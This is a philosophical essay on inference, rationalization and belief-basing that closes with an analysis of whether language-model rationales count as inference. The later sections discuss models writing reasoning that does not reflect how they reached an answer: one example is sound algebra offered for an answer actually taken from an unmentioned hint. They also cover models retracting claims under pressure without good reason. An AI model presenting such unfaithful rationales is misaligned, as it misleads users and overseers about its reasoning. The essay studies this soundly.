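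The condition would also explain why a mathematician and a scientist react differently to the same criticism. A scientist needn't worry if told that the evidence makes a conclusion likely without guaranteeing it, but a mathematician told this about a proof has a problem. Boghossian attributes the difference to how each takes the premises to support the conclusion. He also uses the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The theorem follows from the basic axioms of arithmetic, but nobody can infer it from them in one step. Boghossian thinks this is because ordinary people can't see that the axioms support it without Andrew Wiles's proof.

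The taking condition risks the regress that Lewis Carroll described. If taking the premises to support the conclusion is a further belief, and a person has to infer that belief or infer something from it, then every inference requires another one before it. Boghossian now answers that people have an intuition that the premises support the conclusion, and that this intuition can guide them without further inference, just as a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to the left can act on that intention without inferring anything.

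### Inference without taking

McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, object that the condition requires too much of children and animals. One of Boghossian's own examples is a child playing hide-and-seek who sees a friend's bicycle leaning against a tree and decides that the friend must be hiding somewhere else. The child seems to infer this, but may have no concept of one claim supporting another. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, describes a still younger child who hears the front door open and says "Dada!" Boghossian suggests that quick inferences involve a tacit taking that the person isn't aware of, and that children may acquire a general notion of support at three or four. On this view the toddler is too young to infer that her father is home, and Smithies asks how else she could know it.

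McHugh and Way also doubt that the condition explains what Boghossian wants it to. He says people can't infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the axioms because they can't take the axioms to support it directly. But why they can't take them that way is just as puzzling, and whatever explains it may also explain why they can't make the inference, so the condition may not be needed. As for the scientist and the mathematician, McHugh and Way point out that people often draw a conclusion without any view on whether the premises guarantee it or only make it likely.

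Smithies explains the depressed man differently. The man probably already believed that the world is full of suffering, and noticing his own fun only brought the belief to mind. The fun is not the basis of the belief. Similarly, when a friend asks us to defend an opinion, the question brings to mind the opinion and some reasons for it, but this doesn't show that the opinion is based on those reasons.

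Smithies argues that the taking condition doesn't even separate inference from association. The depressed man might mistakenly take his fun to support the claim about suffering, and this thought might make him believe, by some odd association, that he is the King of Spain. The premises and the taking have to cause the conclusion in the right way, and philosophers have not agreed on what that way is. Boghossian concedes that the taking condition doesn't solve this problem.

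Wright (2012) also concluded that the condition should be dropped. McHugh and Way would replace it with a weaker one, that people who infer treat their premises as if they supported the conclusion, so the inference is defensible only if the premises do support it. A student who concludes from a horoscope that the exam will go well, while judging that horoscopes are no evidence about exams, is irrational. This criticism applies even if the student never had the thought that the horoscope supports the conclusion.

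This dispute matters less for rationalization than one might expect, because the critics reject only half of the condition, that a person must think of the premises as supporting the conclusion. Nobody denies the other half, that the premises must help bring about the belief. B thinks the sum supports 10 cents, and C can see that the algebra supports 5, but neither came to believe the answer because of the reasons they wrote down. So on both Boghossian's account and his critics', A inferred the price from the algebra, but B and C did not infer it from their written reasons.

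Justifying a conclusion already reached would count as inference only if a reason became ours when we were ready to cite it. Boghossian considers the proposal that people have inferred a belief from certain premises if those premises caused the belief and they would cite them when asked why they hold it. He objects that a person's readiness to name a reason may be very good evidence of what the reason was, but can't make it the reason. If B sincerely says "because 1.00 plus 0.10 is 1.10", that doesn't change how B reached the conclusion a minute earlier.

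### Rules built into the mind

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, start from psychology instead of responsibility. They say that a move from one thought to another is an inference when it happens because of the thoughts' logical structure, in line with a rule that is part of how the mind works. If a mind with the right rule has the thoughts "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the streets are wet", it will produce "the streets are wet" unless something interferes. The person needn't be aware of the rule or represent it, so no regress starts.

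They distinguish inference from association by what can change each one. Someone who learns that bananas are really red, and that the yellow ones were an elaborate prank, will stop inferring that a thing is yellow because it is a banana. Evidence doesn't break an association in this way. An association weakens only when a person repeatedly encounters each idea without the other.

People seem to make some inferences of this kind without noticing. In one experiment that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe, participants saw a sentence of the form "if p then q" for two and a half seconds. The researchers then flashed "p" for a twentieth of a second, too briefly for participants to notice, and this made q easier to process. Flashing "q" did not make p easier to process, and p doesn't follow from q and "if p then q". If the words had only reminded people of each other, we would expect an effect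 in both directions.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow that taking plays a part in a richer kind of inference, in which the person is also ready to endorse the step by thinking "this, therefore that". They imagine a logician whose theory rejects the rule behind the inference about the rain. Her mind would still follow the rule, but she wouldn't endorse the conclusion as following from the premises. They don't discuss the reverse case, but a person can also endorse "this, therefore that" when no such step produced the belief, as B does.

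The most relevant case in Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's paper is one that most psychologists would call rationalization. Marcus goes through a harsh and degrading initiation to join a fraternity, and afterwards he likes it more than a member of a similar fraternity who joined without hazing likes his. If Marcus's attitude came from association, he should like the fraternity less, because the hazing felt bad. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think he unconsciously reasons that he isn't stupid, that he would be stupid to suffer all this for a mediocre group, and that the group must therefore be excellent. They cite a finding that the effect disappears when people have a low opinion of themselves, as it should if the inference depends on the premise that one isn't stupid.

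If this is right, Marcus does infer that the fraternity is excellent, but from premises he would hardly mention to anyone. If he praises its loyalty and its parties, those reasons are a rationalization, but he still inferred the belief. So someone whose stated reasons came after the belief may still have reached it by inference. C probably inferred the answer too, from the premise that the friend had said so and is usually right.

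### What a person infers when looking for reasons

On Mercier and Sperber's account, the rationalizer still infers something, namely that one thing is a good reason for another. This intuition is a new representation, so it counts as the output of an inference. B and C each make an inference of this kind without thereby inferring the price. When B thinks of the sum, B wrongly infers that it is a good reason to answer 10 cents. When C follows the algebra, C correctly infers that it shows the price to be 5 cents.

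The intuition in this account closely resembles the one Boghossian uses to stop the regress, since both are impressions that one thing supports another, and neither has to be backed by an argument. But Boghossian makes the impression part of every inference in his sense, while Mercier and Sperber treat it as the result of one special kind of inference. The pedestrian who sees a car coming and doesn't cross has no need of it. Mercier and Sperber therefore agree with McHugh and Way, and with Smithies, that people usually infer without thinking about support.

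Justifying a conclusion already reached is a kind of inference, in which the reasoner infers that something is a reason for that conclusion. The inference can be good even when the conclusion is false. For example, a lawyer may judge correctly that an alibi is the strongest point in favour of a guilty client.

### Whether the steps hold, and whether the belief rests on them

When people ask whether someone "really reasoned" to an answer, they often treat two questions as one. The first is whether the person inferred each step from the one before, and the second is whether the final belief depends on those steps. For A, the answer to both is yes. C may carefully infer each line of the algebra from the last, but would believe the answer is 5 cents anyway because of the friend.

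The two are easy to confuse because the last line of the algebra has the same content as the belief. Boghossian's definition helps separate them because it allows inference to connect suppositions as well as beliefs. C can suppose that the prices are as the puzzle describes and infer what the ball would then cost, without the result affecting what C believes about the ball.

The answers can also differ in the other direction. A pupil who has learned to "move the number across and change the sign", without knowing why it works, may believe the result only because the procedure gave it. The belief then rests on the steps, but it is doubtful whether the pupil inferred each step from the last or just followed an instruction.

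Finding out whether the belief or the reasons came first doesn't settle the matter either. In a commentary on an article about rationalization, the philosophers Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel describe Dana, who gets $20 in change at a newsstand when the cashier meant to give her $1. She notices the mistake but thinks that someone who can't count change shouldn't be selling newspapers, and that the paper he sold her last week was damp anyway, so she keeps the money. If she had seen someone else do this, she would have thought it plainly wrong.

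Dana thinks of her reasons before she decides, and she might have returned the money if she hadn't been able to think of any, so they helped to cause what she did. But Ellis and Schwitzgebel say that these reasons are not the real basis of her view, because if someone showed that last week's paper was dry, she would look for another reason. Her view rests on her desire for the $20, which also determines what she looks for and accepts. Removing a possible support is therefore a better test of a belief's basis than asking what the person thought of first.

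### How a belief gets a new basis

According to Boghossian, an inference can add a belief, remove one, make a person more or less confident, or change the basis on which the person holds a belief. By this definition, C can infer something from the algebra even though C believed the answer was 5 cents both before and after doing it.

Writing out the algebra is not enough to bring about the change. Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, argues that a belief keeps its original basis unless the person explicitly reconsiders the matter, even if they have forgotten what that basis was. One of his reasons is based on long proofs. Nobody can keep every step of a long proof in mind, so mathematicians depend on memory and written notes. But their knowledge of the theorem still rests on the steps of the proof, because memory preserves those steps without adding evidence.

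C therefore has to reopen the question and answer it from the algebra. McHugh and Way suggest that someone who bases a belief on certain grounds is disposed to reaffirm it on those grounds when the question comes up again. So if C has changed the basis of the belief, C will go back to the algebra and not to what the friend said. A belief can also rest on both the friend's word and the algebra, and then if C loses one, the other still supports it.

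Mathematicians often look for a proof of something they already believe. Archimedes told Eratosthenes in a letter that he first found some results, including the volume of a sphere, by a mechanical method in which he imagined balancing slices of one solid against slices of another. He didn't count this as a proof, so he proved the results by geometry afterwards, and he remarked that a proof is easier to find when one already has some knowledge of the answer. Most number theorists likewise expected Fermat's Last Theorem to be true well before Wiles proved it in the 1990s. By then, computers had confirmed it for every exponent up to four million.

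Nobody would call Archimedes or Wiles a rationalizer, although each argued for a conclusion he already accepted. They were looking for a better basis for it, and they would have noticed if they had failed to find one. Boghossian even thinks that when a conclusion simply comes to us and feels right, full rationality requires us to ask whether to endorse it and to set out the reasoning that is supposed to lead to it. B was right to look for reasons after having the feeling, but should have checked something that could have shown the feeling was wrong, such as the difference between the two prices.

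A later argument adds less support the more easily the person would have found one for a false conclusion. Suppose the friend is right four times out of five, so C starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the answer. A strict C would find a convincing argument 95% of the time if the answer were right and 5% of the time if it were wrong, so finding one should raise the odds to 76 to 1. For a C who is eager to agree with the friend, the figures might be 95% and 50%, so finding an argument should raise the odds only to 7.6 to 1, a probability of about 88%. Many people are that lenient about politics, though few are about algebra. The experiment by Trouche and colleagues suggests that people are most lenient when they think an argument is their own.

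### Reasoning as answering to other people

The accounts so far concern what goes on in one person's mind. Smithies mentions that adults also challenge one another's beliefs and judge the answers, a social practice that philosophers sometimes call the game of giving and asking for reasons. Smithies holds that much inference happens without this practice.

Other philosophers make the exchange of reasons central. Robert Brandom argued in *Making It Explicit* (1994) that a person who asserts something takes on a commitment, which others may ask them to justify. Anthony Laden, in *Reasoning: A Social Picture* (2012), describes reasoning as a continuing activity in which a speaker invites listeners to accept a statement as speaking for them too. People who reason in this way need not be trying to reach a conclusion.

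On such views, how C reached the answer matters less than whether C can defend it. If C can explain each line of the algebra and answer objections to it, C is as entitled as A to assert that the ball costs 5 cents. B is no longer entitled to assert B's answer once someone points out the mistake. This fits everyday life, where listeners usually care more about whether a claim is true than about how the speaker reached it.

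Dana's case shows why the basis of a belief still matters to other people. Ellis and Schwitzgebel say that in an ideal exchange, people offer the reasons that really sustain their beliefs, so others can change their minds by refuting those reasons. When the stated reasons are not the real ones, a critic can refute all of them without changing the person's mind.

But giving others a reason for a belief can also turn that reason into a basis for the belief. Mercier and Sperber hold that people who justify themselves commit themselves to being guided by similar reasons later. If C tells a class that the answer is 5 cents because of the algebra, and would withdraw the answer if someone found a mistake, C's belief has begun to rest on the algebra. The algebra can be a good basis even if C started relying on it to look consistent.

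### Is rationalization useful?

The psychologist Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, argues that rationalization does more than make people look good. By rationalization he means that a person acts, then makes up beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational, and often goes on to adopt them. This is narrower than justifying any conclusion already reached. Wanting to look good more easily explains why people would tell others a flattering story than why they would believe it themselves.

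Cushman argues that people do many things from instinct, habit or social custom, without working out what to do from their beliefs and desires. But evolution, experience and culture have shaped these influences, so what people do tends to be useful. By asking what would have made an action sensible, people can recover information that was never available to their reasoning. Someone who instinctively jumps back from a snake may conclude that they jumped because they believed snakes are dangerous. Cushman calls this a fiction, because instinct caused the jump, but a useful one, because many snakes are venomous. Someone who now believes that snakes are dangerous can plan around the danger, for example by keeping children away from long grass.

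Cushman adds that this roughly follows the rules of probability. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that snakes are dangerous, and that people would jump back 90% of the time from a dangerous animal and 10% of the time from a harmless one. After jumping back, the person should raise their estimate to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. The theory that snakes shoot crossbows would explain the jump just as well, but its probability was close to zero beforehand and stays there.

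If Cushman is right, rationalization is inference in a fairly full sense, but once again its conclusion isn't what the person is justifying. It starts from the act and ends with a belief about snakes. He says little about people who rationalize beliefs, though the idea may extend to them. B's feeling may have come from a habit of subtracting one price from the other. Looking for a reason could help B notice the habit and then see that it doesn't fit the puzzle.

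The argument depends on the source being reliable. The philosopher Jason D'Cruz, in another commentary, describes a scientist who ignores colleagues' criticism and decides her ideas are too original for them to understand. Her refusal came from wishful thinking, so it contains no useful information about her research, and her rationalization makes it harder for her to correct course. Cushman accepts that rationalization sometimes misleads people but thinks it is useful on average. D'Cruz replies that this is a guess until someone has measured how often helpful and misleading rationalizations occur.

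Other critics question how much rationalization there is to explain. In one of Cushman's main examples, researchers tricked people into thinking they had chosen one holiday destination over another, such as Greece over Thailand, and people then liked the "chosen" place more. Stafford (2020), in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, points out that the average change was about 0.07 on a six-point scale, or roughly 1%. Older and more famous studies found larger effects, but still only 11% to 13% of the scale. Stafford also reconsiders a study in which shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings tended to pick the pair on the right, then gave reasons that had nothing to do with position. Stafford thinks an implausible answer may be quite rational when a psychologist asks which of four identical things is best.

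Audun Dahl and Talia Waltzer go further and argue that rationalization is rare. In their own study, 81% of people said it would be wrong to push one person to his death to save five others, and nearly half of those people explained that he had nothing to do with the situation. When the researchers told a second group that he had tried to kill the five, only 27% thought pushing him was wrong. This is good evidence that the stated reason was a real one for many people, because far fewer objected when it no longer applied.

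Their other example is less clear. In Fiji, custom forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain kinds of seafood, most of which are toxic. Cushman says that most of the women avoid these foods simply because of the custom, and that a woman could work out from her own behaviour that they are dangerous. Dahl and Waltzer reply that in interviews, most of the women said the foods could harm their babies, so they did have reasons for avoiding them. But Cushman's account predicts that women who follow the custom will come to believe this. The interviews can't show whether the belief or the avoidance came first.

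Altay and Mercier (2020), in *Rationalizations primarily serve reputation management, not decision making*, accept that rationalization evolved because it is useful, but think that its use is social. They argue that if it evolved to improve people's decisions, it should work in much the same way whether or not anyone is watching, and they cite experiments in which people felt less need to rationalize actions they had performed in private. They also cite a study in which having to justify choices between products made participants in Hong Kong more likely to pick a compromise option and participants in the United States less likely to, in line with what each culture approves of. They think people stick to their rationalizations because listeners would think less of someone who gave a reason and then ignored it.

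This explains why people adjust their reasons to suit an audience, which Cushman's account does not. But it doesn't easily explain some of the evidence that Cushman reviews. In experiments where people choose between two things that they like about equally, they later value the chosen one more, even if they can't remember which one they chose. Other primates show the same effect, and they don't give reasons to protect a reputation for consistency. Altay and Mercier could answer that only preferences changed, and that nobody made up a belief to explain a choice. If so, much of the classic evidence for rationalization is not about rationalization, which brings them closer to Stafford's view.

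The two accounts differ most clearly over people who act alone and never expect to explain themselves. Cushman predicts that they will still form new beliefs to fit what they did, especially when the behaviour came from a dependable source. He also predicts that they will discount obvious mistakes, such as jumping away from a rubber snake. Altay and Mercier predict that people in this situation will mostly not form such beliefs.

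## Does a language model's rationale count as inference?

Solver A worked out the price of the ball by algebra, while solver C got the answer from a friend and then wrote the same algebra. A language model can also write that algebra. Whether it has inferred the price depends on how it came to write the algebra and on what we mean by inference. Engineers call any run of a trained model inference, and in that sense the answer is trivially yes.

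### Running a model and predicting text

Engineers distinguish training, which sets a model's weights, from inference, which is running the trained model to produce text. In this sense a model performs inference even when it writes a shopping list. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) note this technical usage in *How LLMs Might Think* and treat it as an open question whether the process is really a form of inference, and therefore of thinking.

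Statisticians use "inference" for going from a sample to a generalization, which in machine learning usually amounts to prediction. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, proposes that when researchers say models "reason" they could nearly always say "infer" in this sense. Højer describes a model as a function that takes a text and gives a probability to each possible next token. On this view, anything that looks like logic is a regularity in those probabilities, and we can measure how strong it is. Suppose a model reads that it rained and that if it rained, the streets are wet. If it gives "the streets are wet" a probability of 0.97, it falls short of the logical rule by 0.03. If we reword the premises without changing their logic and the probability drops to 0.90, the model's predictions have shifted by at least 0.07 with no logical basis. Training on next-token prediction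 does not force either number to zero, so Højer concludes that models reproduce patterns in their data and do not reason.

The measurements are useful, but they don't settle whether the model is inferring. A model might give the conclusion a probability of 0.97 because it applies a general rule and sometimes slips, or because it has seen many similar sentences. Højer's description fits both. People don't always follow logical rules either, as the syllogism experiments showed. In their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) call it a "redescription fallacy" to conclude that because a model learned by predicting tokens, predicting tokens is all it does.

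Mercier and Sperber's broad definition of inference is easy to satisfy. If a model's activations represent rain and wet streets, as Goldstein and Levinstein think they plausibly do, then a model that goes from representing rain to representing wet streets has made an inference, much like a pedestrian who sees a car and doesn't cross. The philosophers' accounts demand more, and whether a rationale counts as inference under them depends on the role it played when the model wrote it.

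### Four kinds of rationale

In the simplest case, the steps are the model's working, and they produce the answer. For example, a model writes b + (b + 1.00) = 1.10, then 2b = 0.10, and would not have reached 5 cents without these steps.

*Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) gives an example of such steps. The researchers gave models a set of relations that put items in order, then asked about pairs that the models could compare only by joining several relations. Pairs further apart in the order required more written reasoning. On one test, two models from the Qwen family had made at least 90% of the necessary links within 512 tokens. Another test reversed the real order of US states by population. In one failed attempt, a model combined its premises properly, but it had joined two chains with "Texas > Kansas", which is true in the real world but was not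 in the prompt.

It is hard to say how often a model's written steps affect its answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) estimates how often the answer depends on individual steps. The estimate was under 18% for general-purpose models. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 91% to 93% on school mathematics, but only 40% on judging the sentiment of reviews. Three tasks are too few to support the paper's claim that R1's reasoning is "uniformly" genuine, especially since Boppana and colleagues found that R1 kept deliberating on recall questions after a probe could already predict its answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, found that the same chain often contains both steps that affect the answer and steps that don't. Over 30% of the steps that Kimi-K2.6 wrote for a set of mathematics problems had almost no effect on its answers.

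A step can also affect the answer without serving as a premise. Millière and Buckner cite work in which models did better after training on invalid or even nonsensical chains of thought. The extra text may help by giving the model more room to compute, whatever the text means. Researchers can test whether the meaning matters by changing a step and checking whether the answer changes in the way the new step implies.

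A model may settle on 5 cents internally and then check that answer by writing that 0.05 and 1.05 add up to 1.10. For Boghossian, an inference need not add a belief, so the check can be an inference about the price even though the model already had the answer, provided that a failed sum would have made it reconsider. If nothing in the check could have changed the answer, the model may have inferred each line without inferring anything about the price that affects its answer.

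The unwritten process that comes before the rationale might also be an inference. Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal method for adding 36 and 59 is a better candidate than DeepSeek-R1's recall of what "New World Order" means, because recall is not inference.

Suppose a model answers 10 cents when it sees the bat-and-ball puzzle. When the prompt adds that a professor thinks the answer is 5 cents, the model writes out the correct algebra, answers 5 cents, and never mentions the professor. Every line follows from the one before. To test whether the model is working the lines out, a researcher could change "2b = 0.10" to "2b = 0.20" and let the model continue. If it writes "b = 0.10", it has derived that line from the altered one. If it then still concludes that the ball costs 5 cents, the answer comes from the professor's hint rather than the algebra, even though the rationale contains sound inferences.

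The model may have inferred the answer from the hint, as C did from the friend's word, if it represented that a professor had given the answer and that professors are usually right. Or the hint may have made "5 cents" more likely the way "Curiosity killed the" makes "cat" more likely. We can't determine from the model's written steps which of these happened.

Zaman and Srivastava found that the hint can also influence the answer through the reasoning steps. In that case, the model resembles Dana, who would have found other reasons for keeping the change if someone had refuted hers.

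If a user asks why the ball costs 5 cents and the model replies with the algebra, the model has at most inferred that the algebra supports the answer it already gave. Chalmers notes that when a system doesn't use a chain of thought itself, a chain that researchers generate for it plays no role in the system, and it is even less clear why the text should reflect what happened inside. An explanation given after the answer has the same problem. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes an earlier argument that people read such text as a report on a process merely because a model learned to produce the two together.

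Philosophers who see reasoning as an exchange between people, however, consider it normal for a speaker to give a reason afterwards, when someone asks for one. The explanation can also become a basis for later answers, because it is part of the model's input for every token it writes afterwards in that conversation. If the user next asks for the price of the bat, the model may work it out from the algebra in the explanation.

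The table shows what each account implies. The last row lists what else must be true for each account to apply to a language model.

| Rationale | Taking condition | Rule-guided account | Social picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | The model infers the answer if it draws each line because it takes the earlier ones to support it | The model infers the answer if a built-in rule leads from line to line | The model offers reasons that others can test, and refuting them should change the answer |
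| Checking | The model infers a new basis, or more confidence, if a failed check would matter | The check is inference, and the unwritten process before it may be too | A good check entitles the model to its answer |
| Arguing for a hint | The model may infer the steps, but not the answer from them | The steps may be inferences, and so may the move from hint to answer | The model can defend the answer, but refuting its reasons may not change it |
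| Explaining afterwards | The model infers at most that something supports the answer | The steps may be inferences, but the answer came earlier | This is ordinary reason-giving if the model is bound by what it says |
| What else must be true | The model has something like beliefs, and impressions that one thing supports another | Its representations have parts, as sentences do, and its rules respond to that structure | Someone can hold the speaker to its claims |

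### Can a model only associate?

Gottlieb and colleagues address these assumptions, beginning with an argument by the philosophers Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang that ChatGPT doesn't think. Stoljar and Zhang hold that a thinker must be rational, meaning that most of its inferences are correct. If ChatGPT had beliefs to reason from, they argue, those beliefs would be about statistical patterns among words, which don't support conclusions about the world. They conclude that ChatGPT would not be rational and therefore doesn't think.

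Gottlieb and colleagues reply that a bad inference is still an inference. A teacher who marks a pupil's inference as wrong doesn't conclude that the pupil made none. If models reasoned as badly as Stoljar and Zhang suppose, they would be irrational thinkers.

Their own view is that if models think at all, they probably only associate. They rely on Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's point that evidence can break an inference but not an association, and say that only two things can weaken an association. One is extinction, in which someone repeatedly meets, for example, the smell of a dish without the sickness that once followed it. The other is counterconditioning, in which the smell comes to go with something good. Gottlieb and colleagues therefore ask how we can change a model's habits:

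- Further pretraining looks like extinction. A model that has seen only the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will follow "sleep" with "furiously", and will gradually stop when it reads an encyclopedia in which the two words rarely meet.
- Fine-tuning on human ratings looks like counterconditioning. If raters give low scores to "that's a stupid question", the model learns not to write it.
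- Changing the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words affects everything at once, like an electrode in the brain, so it reveals little about any particular step of thought.
- Chatting looks most like giving reasons. A user can tell a model that Baltimore is not in Texas, and the model will stop calling it the capital of Texas.

The argument depends on the last case. Gottlieb and colleagues say that a thinker can act on a reason only if the thinker believes it. They locate a model's beliefs, if it has any, in its weights, and a conversation does not change the weights. So the user's remark can't become one of the model's beliefs, and the model can't act on it as a reason.

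Gottlieb and colleagues cite Chalmers for the claim that standing beliefs are in the weights. But Chalmers distinguishes standing beliefs from active judgments. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even when asleep, while a judgment that France has just won more medals than Australia is active at a particular time. He says the activations would hold the active judgments in a neural network. The user's remark about Baltimore does change the activations. Gottlieb and colleagues count judgments as thoughts at the start of their paper, so they need a further reason why a judgment that doesn't change the weights can't serve as a premise.

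A model with frozen weights won't remember the remark in its next conversation, but that doesn't rule out drawing a conclusion from it in this one. A person with severe amnesia can draw a conclusion from a remark they won't remember tomorrow.

Gottlieb and colleagues also concede that some of what models do in a conversation doesn't look much like associative learning. For example, a model told that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7 can answer that 4 goes with 9. They say this doesn't count as changing the model by giving it reasons. That may be right as a definition, but the example still suggests that the model can use a rule it has just picked up, which was the ability in question.

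### Rules that ignore the subject

Millière and Buckner approach the question by looking at what happens inside a model, using a distinction from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Some computations work only for particular contents, like the one that produces "cat" after "Curiosity killed the". Others apply in the same way to any content, like the rule that takes us from "if p then q" and "p" to "q". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account of inference requires the second kind, along with representations that have a sentence-like structure.

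Millière and Buckner discuss a study in which Wu and colleagues trained a small model on computer programs whose variables take their values from one another. For example, a program might set a to 5, then b to a, then c to b, and the model would have to give the value of c. Wu and colleagues found that the model first relied on shallow shortcuts, but later in training learned a general method for tracing such chains that didn't depend on which variables or values were involved. This is good evidence that the type of network behind chatbots can learn a general procedure. It doesn't show that a chatbot uses one when it writes a rationale, and Millière and Buckner think it is still open whether this model's procedure meets the full requirements of the rule-guided account.

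Results are more mixed for models trained on ordinary text. Kim and colleagues found a mechanism for syllogisms that works regardless of subject, but other parts of the model, which carry knowledge of the world, could override it when the conclusion was unbelievable. The Argentinian students similarly accepted invalid arguments for true conclusions. This suggests that being biased by content doesn't prove a model has no rules, unless we say the same of the students. Rules and associations can operate together in a mind, and they may well do so in a model.

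Buckner has proposed a much less demanding account of inference, meant to cover animals. Lions normally leave giraffes alone, but some in Africa have learned that a giraffe is safe to attack when its legs are stuck in a sandy riverbed. On Buckner's view, a lioness who recognises this situation and attacks has made an inference by judging that the scene is of a familiar type. Inference, on this account, is a refined kind of association. If this is right, models could still infer even if Gottlieb and colleagues are correct that they only associate. Much of the dispute would then be about where to draw the line between association and inference.

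The taking condition is harder to satisfy because it seems to require belief. Goldstein and Levinstein consider it unsettled whether models have beliefs and desires as people do. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, in work that Millière and Buckner describe, examined probes meant to detect whether a model regards a statement as true. The probes did worse than chance when tested on the negations of the statements. A probe may have learned to recognise something like a simple, positive sentence, so its success on ordinary statements was not evidence of belief.

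Chalmers suggests a way to avoid part of this problem. A thermostat plausibly represents that the room is at 60 degrees and aims at 70, though few people would say it has a mind. Researchers could look for such states in models without settling whether models have minds or are conscious. An equivalent of Boghossian's taking would be an internal state that represents one claim as supporting another and affects which conclusion the model draws. Boghossian might still object that such a state lacks the responsibility that makes inference something a person does.

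Millière and Buckner find the case for reasoning in models "somewhat tenuous" if reasoning requires a person's beliefs and endorsement, but increasingly promising, at least in principle, if it requires only the right kind of steps between structured representations. That seems fair for models in general. To judge a particular rationale, we would also need to know which of the four kinds it is, since a model that can reason by rules can still write an argument for a conclusion that came from a hint.

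### Reason-shaped prose

On Brandom's social account, a speaker's commitments depend on other people, who keep track of them and of whether the speaker is still entitled to them. Finding the right mechanism inside a model therefore wouldn't be enough to show that its rationale counts as inference. Critics object that models write text that looks like reasons without being bound by it.

Sambrotta (2026) develops this objection in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, accepting that chatbots offer reasons, respond to challenges and retract claims, but regarding all this as a simulation of assertion. Sambrotta distinguishes following a rule from behaving in a way that happens to fit one. When children learn to speak, adults treat them as answerable for what they say and expect them to correct it. Training adjusts a model to produce probable or highly rated text, and in Sambrotta's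 view a statistical pattern, however refined, is not a norm. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) similarly describes models as producing candidate moves in the exchange of reasons, while humans decide what standing those moves have.

According to *Saying More Than They Know* (2026), a reader may treat an overconfident claim as an established premise and draw further conclusions from it, and the original speaker will never have to answer for those conclusions. A human expert who repeatedly made overconfident claims would lose people's trust, but a chatbot can make them in thousands of conversations whose users never compare what they were told.

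One reply is that users can hold a model to account by pointing out an error, and the model can then withdraw the claim and change what depends on it. Muhammad tested this on a small scale in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, asking Claude Sonnet in November 2025 whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. The model said that they could provide "genuine comfort" and that regulation was better than a ban. Muhammad then told it to suppose that long-term studies showed they made users more withdrawn and worsened their mental health. The model agreed that this would contradict its earlier claim, and said that a ban would be easier to defend if the harm were severe and widespread. But it never said in its own voice that the claim about comfort was false. Muhammad concludes that the model talked about revising its view without quite doing so.

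This is one conversation, and the model's reply can be read more charitably. The studies were hypothetical, so a careful person might also say "if that were true, I would have to reconsider." Muhammad admits that people also forget what they said and disguise their reversals as nuance. A better test would give the model real evidence and then ask a question whose answer depends on the withdrawn claim.

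Withdrawing a claim proves little by itself. Kumaran and colleagues' models changed their answers too readily when an adviser disagreed without giving reasons. A speaker who retracts everything under pressure is not answerable for anything, because the retractions don't depend on whether the objections were good. Sadhu and colleagues found models that recognised that a new fact weakened their conclusion but still kept it. That is closer to what Muhammad describes, and it comes from a much larger set of cases.

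Sambrotta's distinction between norms and statistical patterns is also less secure than it looks. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) suggests that players inside a language game follow its norms, while an observer outside the game can describe the same behaviour as a set of dispositions. If so, describing a model in terms of probabilities doesn't show that it follows no norms, since we could also describe a human community from outside. Sambrotta would answer that the community's members hold one another responsible, and this is the stronger part of the objection. Users may correct a model, but it doesn't lose standing with them as a friend would, and it usually doesn't remember the correction in its conversations with others. Developers can retrain it, but that changes its habits without holding it responsible.

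How much follows depends on what an assertion is. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) distinguishes theories that define assertions by the norms that govern them, by their effects, by their causes, and by the commitments that come with them. If effects are enough, a model that leads a reader to believe the ball costs 5 cents has asserted that it does. If commitment is essential, we need to find someone who is committed to the claim. Sambrotta rejects the idea that models speak on behalf of someone else, because in an ordinary chat nobody clearly takes responsibility for the content. This argument is less convincing when a company uses a chatbot to answer customers' questions, since the company may well have to stand by the answers.

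Even if the objection succeeds, models may still make inferences. Smithies's toddler hears the door and infers that her father is home, though nobody holds her to account for it. The objection would show that a model's rationale may lack something that makes human reasons valuable, which is that others can hold the speaker to them.

### What a sceptic and a defender would have to show

People make the same kinds of mistakes as language models, so a sceptic needs to show that the models' mistakes follow a different pattern. If people solved the bat-and-ball puzzle equally well with familiar and invented objects, while a model's success fell sharply with the invented ones, that would suggest the model had learned the familiar puzzle rather than a method for solving it. A sceptic who relies on association must also explain why something a model holds only in its activations can't be a premise.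 One who relies on commitment should show that a model's retractions are superficial, for instance by getting it to withdraw a claim and finding that it still uses the claim a few questions later.

A defender would need to change what a model represents partway through its reasoning and show that the later steps change to match. Researchers have done something similar with a model trained on records of Othello games. When they changed its internal representation of a square from a black piece to a white one, its next moves fit the altered board. In the ball problem, changing a line of the algebra should change the final price accordingly, and the result should hold with made-up goods and currencies. To meet the taking condition, the defender would also have to find the state that represents the algebra as supporting the price, and show that the model stops drawing the conclusion when that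 state is removed but the algebra is left in place.

Testing whether a model is committed to its rationale requires a different experiment, in which users raise both good and bad objections to the same rationale. The model should retract a claim only when the objection is good. It should also retract whatever followed from that claim. For example, if it retracts the price of the ball, it should retract the price of the bat as well.
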